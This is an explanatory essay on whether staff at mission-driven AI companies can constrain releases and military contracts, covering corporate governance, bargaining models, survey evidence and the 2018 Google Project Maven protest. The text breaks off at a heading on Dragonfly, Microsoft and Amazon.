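# Mission-driven AI companies and the power of employees over releases and military use

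## What a mission-driven AI company is, and what counts as staff constraining it

A mission-driven company is a business that states a public purpose beyond profit and uses that purpose to recruit, raise money or shape its legal form. Several of the firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence are mission-driven. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (in its usage, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar promise in its certificate of incorporation. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has no such legal document but makes the same kind of promise to the researchers it hires. Since 2018, people at these companies have signed petitions, refused assignments and resigned over products their employers wanted to release and over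 work for armed forces. Some companies later changed course, but it is harder to establish whether staff caused the change, and answering that starts with who has the legal right to decide.

### How a mission gets into a company

At its weakest, a company's mission is a statement on its website that the chief executive can easily change. A company can go further and register as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form available in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

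The legal form allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit but does little to require it, and they largely decide how to balance the two. Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule, under which a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over neglect of the purpose, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. An engineer with several years of stock grants might own enough to sue, but she would do so as an investor, since her job gives her no comparable right.

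Missions also matter in hiring. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that its present structure helps it to "attract and retain the talent needed to advance the mission". *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's proposals for more democratic AI companies, describes the employees of leading laboratories as people of high conviction who want to build something that transforms the world.

The same employees usually own stock. *Amoral Drift* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with such large stakes in future profits that they push a company towards profit even after its founders have shielded the board from ordinary investors. Its main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed. The chapter's account of both companies' legal forms is now out of date,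 but its point about stock has, if anything, grown stronger. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Giving employees more power therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen the mission, and may weaken it.

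### Who controls OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned over the restructuring, says the Foundation shares the right to remove them. Employees own part of the company but choose none of its directors. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation owned only 26% of the equity, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

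The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records the terms on which the state agreed not to object. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, can require precautions, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, which keeps employees and managers out of those seats. None of the terms specifically addresses military customers, so the mission-only rule would apply to a defence contract only if the directors treated the contract as a safety or security matter.

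The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) quotes Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trust consists of five people with no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special share that lets it elect directors. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees and sitting trustees have elected new ones since, so staff have no part in choosing them. The trustees' power grew in steps, from one board seat out of five at the start to four out of seven by the time of the stock market listing.

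The seven co-founders hold another special share through Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the listing documents, explains that those matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Neither the Trust nor the founders' share gives direct control over any particular product. For example, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and can only elect directors who might do so.

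Anthropic also created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes these as carrying votes on limited matters and no economic rights. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees receive the votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and the votes lapse when the founders' share does. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If his reading is right, the employees' votes mainly strengthen the founders against the trustees and don't help an employee who disagrees with the founders. Neither account describes a staff vote on releases or customers.

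Google DeepMind has the simplest structure of the three. It is a division of Google, which is a subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no public benefit clause and no trust above its board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through shares with ten votes each, while the stock Google grants to employees has none. DeepMind's stated aim of building AI responsibly for humanity's benefit may guide its employees, but it gives them no legal power over Alphabet's directors.

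None of the three companies gives ordinary staff a vote on what it releases or whom it supplies, though Anthropic lets them vote on some other questions. Employees have more say at some other companies. German law puts workers' representatives on the boards of large firms, and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees' shares ten times the voting rights of common stock when it went public in 2021. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends both as models, but it concedes that employees may lack the information to decide well and that a few of them stand to gain a great deal of money.

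### Exit, voice and loyalty

People without a vote can still leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory around these two responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). His theory began with customers but also fits employees. Exit means leaving or credibly threatening to leave. When customers stop buying, managers can tell from falling sales that something is wrong, even if no customer explains why. Hirschman found a flaw in this mechanism when he studied the Nigerian railways, which kept failing even though shippers could switch to lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railway lost the customers who would have complained loudest. An AI laboratory may lose its critics in the same way if its most safety-minded researchers resign.

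Voice is any attempt to change a decision from inside the organization, whether by argument, petition or collective demand. It takes more effort than exit and exposes the speaker to risk, and it works only if people with authority have a reason to listen. Hirschman thought the possibility of exit often gives them one, because managers pay more attention to a complaint when the person making it could leave. But he also saw that people who can leave easily, such as an engineer with three job offers, have less reason to speak up.

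Loyalty is the attachment that makes a person slower to leave. In Hirschman's account, it often leads to voice, because a loyal member stays and tries to repair the organisation, but it can also lead to silence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts, partly because they believed policy would get worse without them. An employee who thinks AI is dangerous, and that her employer is the most careful of the companies building it, has the same reason to stay and can use it to excuse saying little.

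### What counts as a constraint

Staff constrain a company when a decision comes out differently, or on different terms, because of what they did or what managers expected them to do. Showing this means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the staff had kept quiet. Nobody can observe the alternative, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as earlier drafts, budgets, testimony from people in the room, or the fate of similar contracts that drew no complaints. Constraint through expectations is even harder to show. If a manager never bids for a contract because she foresees a revolt, staff have constrained the company, but there will be no petition as evidence. The definition applies whatever the staff's motives, so it includes staff who force a board to give up a decision it made for the sake of the mission.

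Agreement and consultation can look like staff constraint without being it. Anthropic's leaders held to their own limits on military use in the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, and where managers already want what the staff want, a supportive letter may change nothing. In a consultation, executives may hear objections and then carry out their original plan. Delay is harder to classify. A month's delay changes the terms of a release if the company uses it to run a safety test, but only postpones the release if the company is waiting for the anger to pass.

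In displacement, the company does change its decision and turns down the work, which another supplier then does. The staff have constrained their employer, but the armed force may end up with much the same software. That outcome satisfies an employee who wanted no part in the project, but not one who wanted to prevent the use of AI in it.

The cases from 2018 to 2026 all raise the same five questions:

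1. Did the decision change? A cancelled contract or a withheld model would count, and a statement of regret would not.
2. Did its terms change? A company may go ahead but accept a narrower use, an outside review or a right to withdraw.
3. Did the change last, or did the company return to the same work once attention had moved elsewhere?
4. Did another supplier do the work?
5. What else could explain the result? Money, law, bad publicity and the customer's own preferences are the usual candidates.

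Suppose an AI company supplies image-analysis software to a defence ministry for $12 million a year but spends $15 million a year doing the work. In March, the finance director recommends letting the contract lapse. In May, 900 of the company's 4,000 employees sign a petition against the contract. In June, the chief executive announces that the company will not renew it, citing the company's values, and publishes a rule against any future work on weapons targeting. The ministry hires a competitor in October.

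The contract ended and the ministry now gets its software from another supplier, but the finance director's memo suggests the contract would have ended without the petition. If the chance that the executives would drop it was 80% before May and 95% afterwards, the petition added 15 percentage points, much less than the signatories are likely to claim. The targeting rule is better evidence of staff influence, provided nobody had drafted it before May, because a loss of $3 million a year explains why a company would leave one contract but not why it would restrict its freedom to take profitable ones. Whether the rule lasts will become clear only when the company is offered a profitable targeting contract.

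The conclusion about the contract could also change if the company had a second government contract that lost just as much money and drew no employee petition, and executives renewed it in the hope of larger orders later. That would show that losses alone did not decide such matters at the company, which would make the petition a much more likely cause.

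## Why a committed workforce might have bargaining power

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers not to work with companies whose results they disagreed with. There were too few researchers to go around, he argued, so "researchers individually have a lot of power". Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quotes the remark and explains it in terms of bargaining power, meaning the ability to impose costs on the other side for not agreeing and to avoid or bear one's own. For a mission-driven company, the claim depends on four premises:

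1. Staff value the mission enough to give something up for it.
2. If the company departs from the mission, they will act, most obviously by leaving.
3. The company cannot easily replace them.
4. Losing them would cost the company more than the disputed contract or product is worth.

All four conditions have to hold for the same people. A company can ignore 500 committed employees if it could replace them quickly, and military contracts won't drive away an irreplaceable researcher who doesn't mind working for an army.

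### What a shared mission is worth to an employer

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, the economists Besley and Ghatak (2005) modelled organisations such as public agencies and charities, whose workers often care about what the organisation does as well as what it pays. In their model, an employer that hires people who share its mission can rely less on bonuses, but may then find the organisation harder to change.

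The model has one employer and one worker. The worker's project succeeds or fails, and more effort makes success likelier. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus, b, for success on top of a fixed wage. Success is worth π to the employer. A worker who shares the mission also gets personal satisfaction from success, worth θ to her in money terms, so she responds to b and θ together. In the 2004 text of the article, Besley and Ghatak show that if she has no strong outside offer and values success less than the employer does, the employer's best bonus is:

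b = (π − θ) / 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth $6 million to a company (π) and $2 million in satisfaction to a worker (θ), and that each $1 million of reward (bonus plus satisfaction) adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The company offers a bonus of $2 million, so the chance of success is 40% and the company expects to make $1.6 million before the fixed wage. If it switches to a mission she doesn't care about, she loses the satisfaction. The company's best bonus rises to $3 million, but the chance of success falls to 30% and the company expects to make $0.9 million. The company would break even on the switch if success under the new mission were worth $8 million to it. In general, it gains from a change of mission only if π rises by more than θ falls.

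When other employers are bidding for a worker, the company has to match what she could get elsewhere. If it changes its mission and she finds the job less satisfying, it has to add a bonus worth as much to her as the satisfaction she loses. Senior AI researchers are usually in this position. The writer Garrison Lovely recalls in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away from it in 2017. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. A rich company may be willing to pay that much to change its mission.

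The employer can also compromise on the mission. In one version of the model, the employer and the worker have different ideal missions and can write the mission into a contract. The employer does best by choosing the midpoint, because a worker who likes the mission more works harder for a smaller bonus. A contract that lets an army use an AI model for logistics but not for targeting might be such a compromise. Besley and Ghatak add that motivated people will hesitate to join if they expect the employer to drift from the mission later, which is a reason to have trustees who protect it.

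The model supports the idea of staff power less than it might seem to, partly because nobody in it organises or threatens to resign. Much of the employer's loss from changing the mission may also be temporary, since it can gradually recruit people who prefer the new one. In its first year of selling to armed forces, a company may lose some employees who believed in the old mission, but by the third year it may have many who joined because of the military work.

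### When management gives way

A simple rule brings the other three premises together. Management yields when the expected cost of losing staff is greater than the net gain from going ahead:

Sum over staff of (chance of leaving × cost of the loss) > net gain from going ahead

The chance of leaving includes only the increase that the decision causes, since some people would have left anyway. The net gain is how much more the company makes from the deal than from what it would do instead.

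In an invented example, an AI company is considering a defence contract that would bring a net gain of $60 million. A thousand ordinary employees sign a petition against it, and ten researchers who are very hard to replace object in private.

| Group | People | Extra chance of leaving | Cost of each loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signatories | 1,000 | 2% | $400,000 | $8 million |
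| Researchers who are very hard to replace | 10 | 20% | $50 million | $100 million |

The petition alone doesn't stop the contract, because $8 million is far less than $60 million. The ten researchers could stop it on their own. The signatories could too, but only if the contract raised each one's chance of leaving by more than 15 percentage points.

Now suppose the government threatens to punish the company for refusing. Managers think refusal carries a one in four chance of losing $1.2 billion of other business, an expected penalty of $300 million. Going ahead avoids that penalty, so the net gain rises to $360 million. The expected cost of losing staff from both groups is still $108 million, so management signs. To change that decision, each of the ten researchers would have to be just over 70 percentage points more likely to leave if the company signed, even though their convictions and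 skills are unchanged. The American government imposed a penalty of this kind in 2026, when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or discourages the military and its contractors from using a supplier.

Management might also accept the contract with limits on use. Suppose the limits reduce the gain from $60 million to $45 million but cut the extra chance of leaving to 5% for the ten researchers and 1% for the signatories. The expected cost of losing staff falls to $29 million, so the company ends up $16 million better off than if it refused. Without the threatened penalty, the limited contract is the best choice, because signing the original would leave the company $48 million worse off than refusing. However, the customer must agree to the limits. If a government insists on an "any lawful use" clause, the company must either accept the contract without those limits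 or refuse it.

The rule leaves out several complications. Some employees may want the contract and leave if the company refuses it. Departures can also lead to other departures, so losing ten people from one team may do far more than ten times the harm of losing one. People who stay may work less hard, as in Besley and Ghatak's model. And managers act on their own estimate of who will leave, so a sincere threat has no effect if they don't believe it.

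### Evidence that staff care and would act

The experiments on whether people accept less money from an employer with a social purpose used short online jobs, which are very different from careers at an AI laboratory. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments in which the workers didn't know they were in a study.

In the first experiment, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some of the 434 workers in her final sample read about the company's charitable giving. Each worker then stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job, up to 30 cents. Burbano picked the actual payment at random and gave the job only to workers willing to accept it, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Those who had read about the charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared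 with 15.8 cents for the rest. She estimated the reduction at about 12%, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message reduced that difference by about 6 cents.

For the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Of the 79 bidders, those who had read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. The effect was smaller when she removed extreme bids. The message about social responsibility also mentioned excellent customer service, which may have influenced some bidders.

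The best workers on Mechanical Turk responded strongly, which lends some support to the bargaining argument because employers least want to lose their best people. But Burbano also found signs that workers saw the charity as evidence that the company would treat them fairly. A purely selfish worker would value fair treatment too, and would have no reason to resign over a military contract. Her later experiments, in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (2019), better fit the idea that workers act on conviction. A message about charitable giving made workers more willing to do extra work, and those who cared most about helping others responded most. Even so, accepting a few dollars less to work for an employer with a good cause is much easier than resigning if it abandons that cause.

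In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. Far fewer strongly opposed work on surveillance tools (20%) or military logistics (6%). If their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

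Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 160 American AI professionals about a broader category, projects that the Defense Department funds. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reported that 38% felt positive about such work and nearly 40% were neutral, which leaves less than a quarter negative. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) took the title of their paper on the survey from two of the answers. One respondent gave "cool projects" as the best reason to take the work, and another gave "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine" as the best reason to refuse it.

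The two surveys are compatible, because people object to some military uses far more than others. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares two surveys, also found that most technology professionals were willing to work on defence projects, though their views varied with the use. The chance of leaving in the yielding rule therefore depends heavily on what the contract allows. Staff who would accept a contract for supply planning might leave over one that permits autonomous weapons.

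These surveys are several years old, and they measured intentions. The phrase "resign or threaten to resign" also combines a hard step with a fairly easy one. Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 that asked what people had done. Of those working in AI, 16% said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This is better evidence for the second premise, although a person can leave without changing anything at the company.

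More recent evidence is less encouraging for the argument. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked pay first among six considerations and ethical concerns last. While 48% had no concern about their labour serving military purposes, 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Respondents thought only 17% of people in their field shared that concern. If employees underestimate their colleagues' objections in the same way, they may not organise even when they have enough support.

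The researchers then tested whether concern affected behaviour. They identified students who had applied to companies involved in something that worried them, such as military work or invasions of privacy, and showed them examples of it. Only 55% said they were now less likely to apply for jobs there. Some of the rest argued that someone else would take the job anyway, while others cited the salary or the employer's prestige.

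The sample was small, and the real level of concern could be even lower because people who volunteer for surveys are often more socially engaged than average. Students looking for their first job may also care less about a company's mission than people who turned down other offers to join it. But a company would hire these students to replace its more junior staff, and most of them seem unlikely to refuse for ethical reasons.

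### Belfield's five factors in 2026

Belfield wrote his analysis after the 2018 protests at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract that the company decided not to renew. He took five factors from labour economics: the company's products, how it makes them, the structure of bargaining, the state of the economy and workers' commitment to acting together. In 2020 he thought all of them except the structure of bargaining favoured AI staff, but conditions in 2026 are more mixed.

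AI products need constant maintenance, so a company can't stockpile them and wait for a dispute with its employees to end. Belfield also thought that companies with millions of ordinary users were more vulnerable to public anger than companies such as Palantir, which sells to large clients. But governments are now important customers too, and they can punish a company for refusing them. Lovely reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for any lawful purpose in classified work, so their popularity with consumers evidently didn't prevent such agreements.

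Few technology workers belonged to unions in 2020, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that could keep them quiet even after they left. Belfield expected this to continue, and for the most part it has, though DeepMind's British staff voted in 2026 to unionise. Employees who would forfeit shares by resigning have a strong reason to stay, while those who have already sold enough to live on can afford to leave. Employees who keep their shares also profit from the contracts they object to.

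Belfield argued that AI companies depended on highly skilled people who were hard to replace. Estimates of the number of people with the right skills ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, and he took high salaries as a sign of a shortage. He expected universities to train many more, which would weaken employees' bargaining power unless demand grew just as fast.

The labour market now looks very different for people at the top and the bottom. Several students in the survey by Abdalla and colleagues said they were desperate for any job in computing, and one feared homelessness. Unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 24 had reached a record 14.5%. Layoffs further weaken the position of ordinary staff, because people who lose their jobs become potential replacements and everyone else becomes more afraid to leave. In the yielding rule, this lowers both the chance that staff will leave and the harm to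 the company if they do.

At the other extreme, leading researchers can command compensation packages worth a billion dollars, according to Lovely. Such pay shows how scarce they are but overstates their power over other decisions. If a researcher adds $60 million a year to a company's value and earns $50 million, losing her costs the company only $10 million a year, plus the disruption of replacing her. She has already used most of her bargaining power to raise her pay. A researcher who adds the same value but earns $5 million has much more left to oppose a contract.

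**Commitment to acting together.** Belfield wondered whether newcomers would share the values of a small community whose members had attended the same conferences for years. He hoped university ethics courses would help. But nearly all the students Abdalla and colleagues surveyed had received some ethics teaching, and they still ranked ethics last. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that AI workers can change what their companies build, but acknowledges that they seem to have resisted less in recent years.

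Employee protest revived somewhat in 2026, when nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The letter doesn't show how many of them would have resigned, or how many of those the companies would have struggled to replace.

### Automation and the peak of staff power

Lovely argues that AI researchers have unusual power now but are building technology that would end it. Companies need them to train better models, but one goal of that training is an AI system that can do AI research by itself. A company with such a system could buy more computer chips instead of hiring researchers. Losing a researcher would then do the company almost no harm, so under the yielding rule her threat to leave would no longer matter, even if she meant it. Lovely expects such a system to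 arrive later than 2026, though he notes growing talk that it could come within the year. He urges researchers to use their power while they have it.

AI could weaken some employees well before it automates all research. Lovely mentions that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, first found that AI tools slowed open-source programmers down and later found that they sped programmers up significantly. If each engineer can do more, a company can cope better with losing some of them. But the few people who decide which experiments to run and judge the results may become more valuable, because each directs much more work. In the earlier example, the 1,000 signatories would lose power first, while the ten researchers might gain some for a time. Petitions would then lose force sooner than private threats from senior researchers.

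Staff power may also have peaked before 2026. Google dropped Project Maven after the protests of 2018, but the letters of 2026 failed to stop the Pentagon agreements. One explanation is that staff had power but didn't use it, because signing a letter does an employer little harm. Lovely takes this view and sees more promise in organising. Supporters of the DeepMind union, for example, have considered "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work that could greatly improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, while continuing with minor updates. Another explanation is that refusing the Pentagon had become so damaging to companies that even a serious threat from staff wouldn't have stopped the agreements.

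A well-supported research strike would help distinguish between the two explanations. If it delayed an important model and Google still kept the contract unchanged, that would suggest Lovely overestimates how much power researchers have left. If companies later automated most of their research but still changed contracts to keep particular scientists, that would count against his prediction about automation, because human researchers would have remained scarce in some way he didn't expect.

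Lovely thinks staff have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a contract with the Pentagon, but he doesn't expect them to stop the companies from trying to automate human work. The rule may explain the difference, since a single contract may be worth less to a company than ten excellent researchers, but its main business is worth far more.

Researchers could try to turn temporary power into permanent rights, such as a contractual ban on military use. DeepMind's founders did this when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much, and Google agreed that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence it built. According to Lovely, the board met once, in 2015. In 2025 Google removed a section of its AI policy that had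 ruled out applications likely to cause harm.

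## Petitions and refusal to do the work: Google and Project Maven, 2018

Google adopted that policy in June 2018, six days after the head of its cloud business told staff that the company would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. By then thousands of employees had signed a petition against the contract, a few engineers had refused related work and about a dozen people had resigned.

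A petition is a written demand that employees sign together. They keep working, so the company loses almost nothing directly. Managers may still worry, because a petition shows how many people object, and customers and future recruits may read about it in the press. In a refusal of assigned work, employees stay at the company but decline a particular task. The company then has to find someone else to do it, which might take an afternoon or long enough to miss a deadline. In a strike, employees stop all their work together to press a demand. The company loses what they would have produced, and the strikers usually lose pay.

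A few employees refusing a task can cost a company more than a large strike. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. Belfield counts the walkout as a strike and credits it with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. The participants withheld at most 20,000 days of work. Nine engineers who refuse a task for six months withhold only about 1,100 days, but the company loses far more if a $10 billion bid depends on the task and nobody else can do it in time.

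### The contract

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* described Maven's first goal as software that could detect vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. The Pentagon could also use Maven to track people as they came and went from different places. Google won its part of the work in September 2017 as a partner of ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, on terms that let neither side issue a press release without the other's consent.

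Google's sales team hoped Maven would lead to more military business. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a member of the team, Aileen Black, who told colleagues that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months and that the budget would grow to $250 million a year. She also connected Maven to a Pentagon plan to move its data to the cloud, apparently the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth $10 billion over ten years. Because of Maven, the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification Google needed for such work, which Black called "priceless".

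Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, was more worried about publicity. She warned in the same exchange that journalists might accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons, and asked her colleagues to protect the company's image. Most of Google's staff had not yet heard of the contract.

### The protest

Most employees outside the cloud division found out about the deal in February 2018, when questions about it spread on internal message boards. Gizmodo broke the story on 6 March. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

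Early that year, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers' objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another of Bloomberg's sources said the engineers only managed to reduce its scope. The feature wasn't very difficult to build, so Google could easily have given the work to others. But colleagues celebrated the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal had set off the larger protests.

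The petition was a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which IT-Online (2018) printed in full. The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven immediately and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They argued that the contract would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. They also anticipated the objection that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, and wrote that Google was different because of its history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its direct reach into billions of people's lives.

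Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that by 4 April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. Google said most people had signed before it could explain the project. The explanation doesn't seem to have won many of them over, because the count had passed 4,000 by 16 May, roughly 5% of full-time staff. About a dozen employees had resigned by then. One of them, quoted in Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract as 4,000 Workers* (2018), told a reporter that he could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith and had begun to wonder why he was still there himself. Gizmodo (2018) described the departures as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, and added that the pressure seemed to have done little to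 change the company's mind.

Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published the emails with the much larger figures. The next morning, Greene told her division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". People at the meeting recalled her saying the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that Google had chosen Maven at a time when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. A week later she admitted to staff by email that the $9 million figure was wrong. She had put off correcting it because she feared the correction would leak.

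### What Google gave up, and for how long

Google had expected Maven to grow but changed its decision and let it lapse. The signatories, however, had asked for immediate cancellation. Greene (2018) rejected that outright in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts", so the Pentagon could count on the full 18 months of work.

Google also restricted what it would do in future, though less than the signatories wanted. In the AI Principles that Google published on 7 June, it promised not to design or deploy AI for four kinds of use:

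- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and anything else with the "principal purpose" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The company said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A ban on "warfare technology" would probably have ruled out some of this work. It's unclear whether the principles would have barred Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that labels objects in a video is to analyse the video, even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target. Managers would decide such questions, since the principles gave staff no vote or right of appeal.

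The first large test came that October, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI. Google said it withdrew because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reported that Google also said it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier.

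The protest may have contributed to both stated reasons. Staff pressure had helped to produce the principles, and the nine engineers had delayed a feature that Google needed for classified work. But Google was already behind Amazon and Microsoft on certification before the engineers' refusal, and it might well have lost the competition. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and divided its replacement among several suppliers. Google took a share in 2022 with its weapons pledge still in place, which suggests that it had never objected to Pentagon cloud work in general.

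Some staff thought Google had begun to work around the restrictions much earlier. In July 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported employees' concerns that the company's AI was still reaching the Pentagon and the police through start-ups it supported, rather than through contentious contracts of its own.

The pledge that the 2018 protest won lasted a little under seven years, until Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The new text refers instead to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Demis Hassabis, who six years earlier had told researchers how much power they had, explained the change with fellow executive James Manyika. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments sharing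 democratic values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security", according to Fortune (2025). The written restriction was therefore no longer in place when Google made its classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026.

The protest did much less to keep AI out of drone warfare. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells largely to governments, took over the Maven work. It was easy to foresee that another company would do so, because Amazon had competed for the original contract and already handled some Maven workloads, and a month after the story broke the Pentagon gave the programme another $100 million. The protest worked for engineers who didn't want to help choose targets themselves, but not for those who hoped to stop the military from using AI for that purpose.

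### Why Google gave way

The simplest rival explanation is that managers dropped Maven to save themselves trouble, since even $15 million was trivial to Google. But the sales team had spent five months trying to win the contract, expected it to grow more than tenfold and valued it as a route to JEDI. Those forecasts may have been too hopeful, but managers who believed even part of them would have expected to lose much more than $15 million. They also tried to limit the loss. In the week she ended Maven, Greene promised that Google would keep serving the military in other ways, which left it free to pursue larger cloud contracts.

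Consumer reputation mattered too. Li had worried about it before any protest, and Greene spoke of the damage from the backlash. But staff created much of the bad publicity. They spread the news internally, talked to reporters, and wrote a letter that gave journalists a story about a divided company. So if Google yielded to bad publicity, its employees still constrained it.

Google may have feared losing recruits, but this is harder to test. A dozen resignations would hardly affect a company of some 80,000 people, though it could suffer badly if it lost the goodwill of the universities that train AI researchers. The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics had signed their own letter asking Google to end the contract. No public figures show that fewer people accepted jobs at Google that spring.

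Executives were also divided, which made it easier to give in. Li had been uneasy from the start, and Hölzle had already made a concession to the nine engineers. Greene wrote that Google had seen the need for AI principles when it first considered the contract, and that its leading AI researchers had helped to guide them. If so, Google might have published some principles without a protest. However, in the leaked emails quoted by The Intercept, managers discussed how to present the deal to the public, not what limits to place on it. Google published its ban on weapons work three months after the story broke, and the ban answered one of the letter's two demands, so the people who signed probably had a large influence on it.

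Surprise also helped the protesters, more than it could help employees in later disputes. Belfield suggests that managers and the government thought they were negotiating only with each other, then found that they also needed the staff's agreement. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who resigned in April, similarly told Bloomberg that management hadn't expected Maven to be so controversial.

### Dragonfly, Microsoft and Amazon

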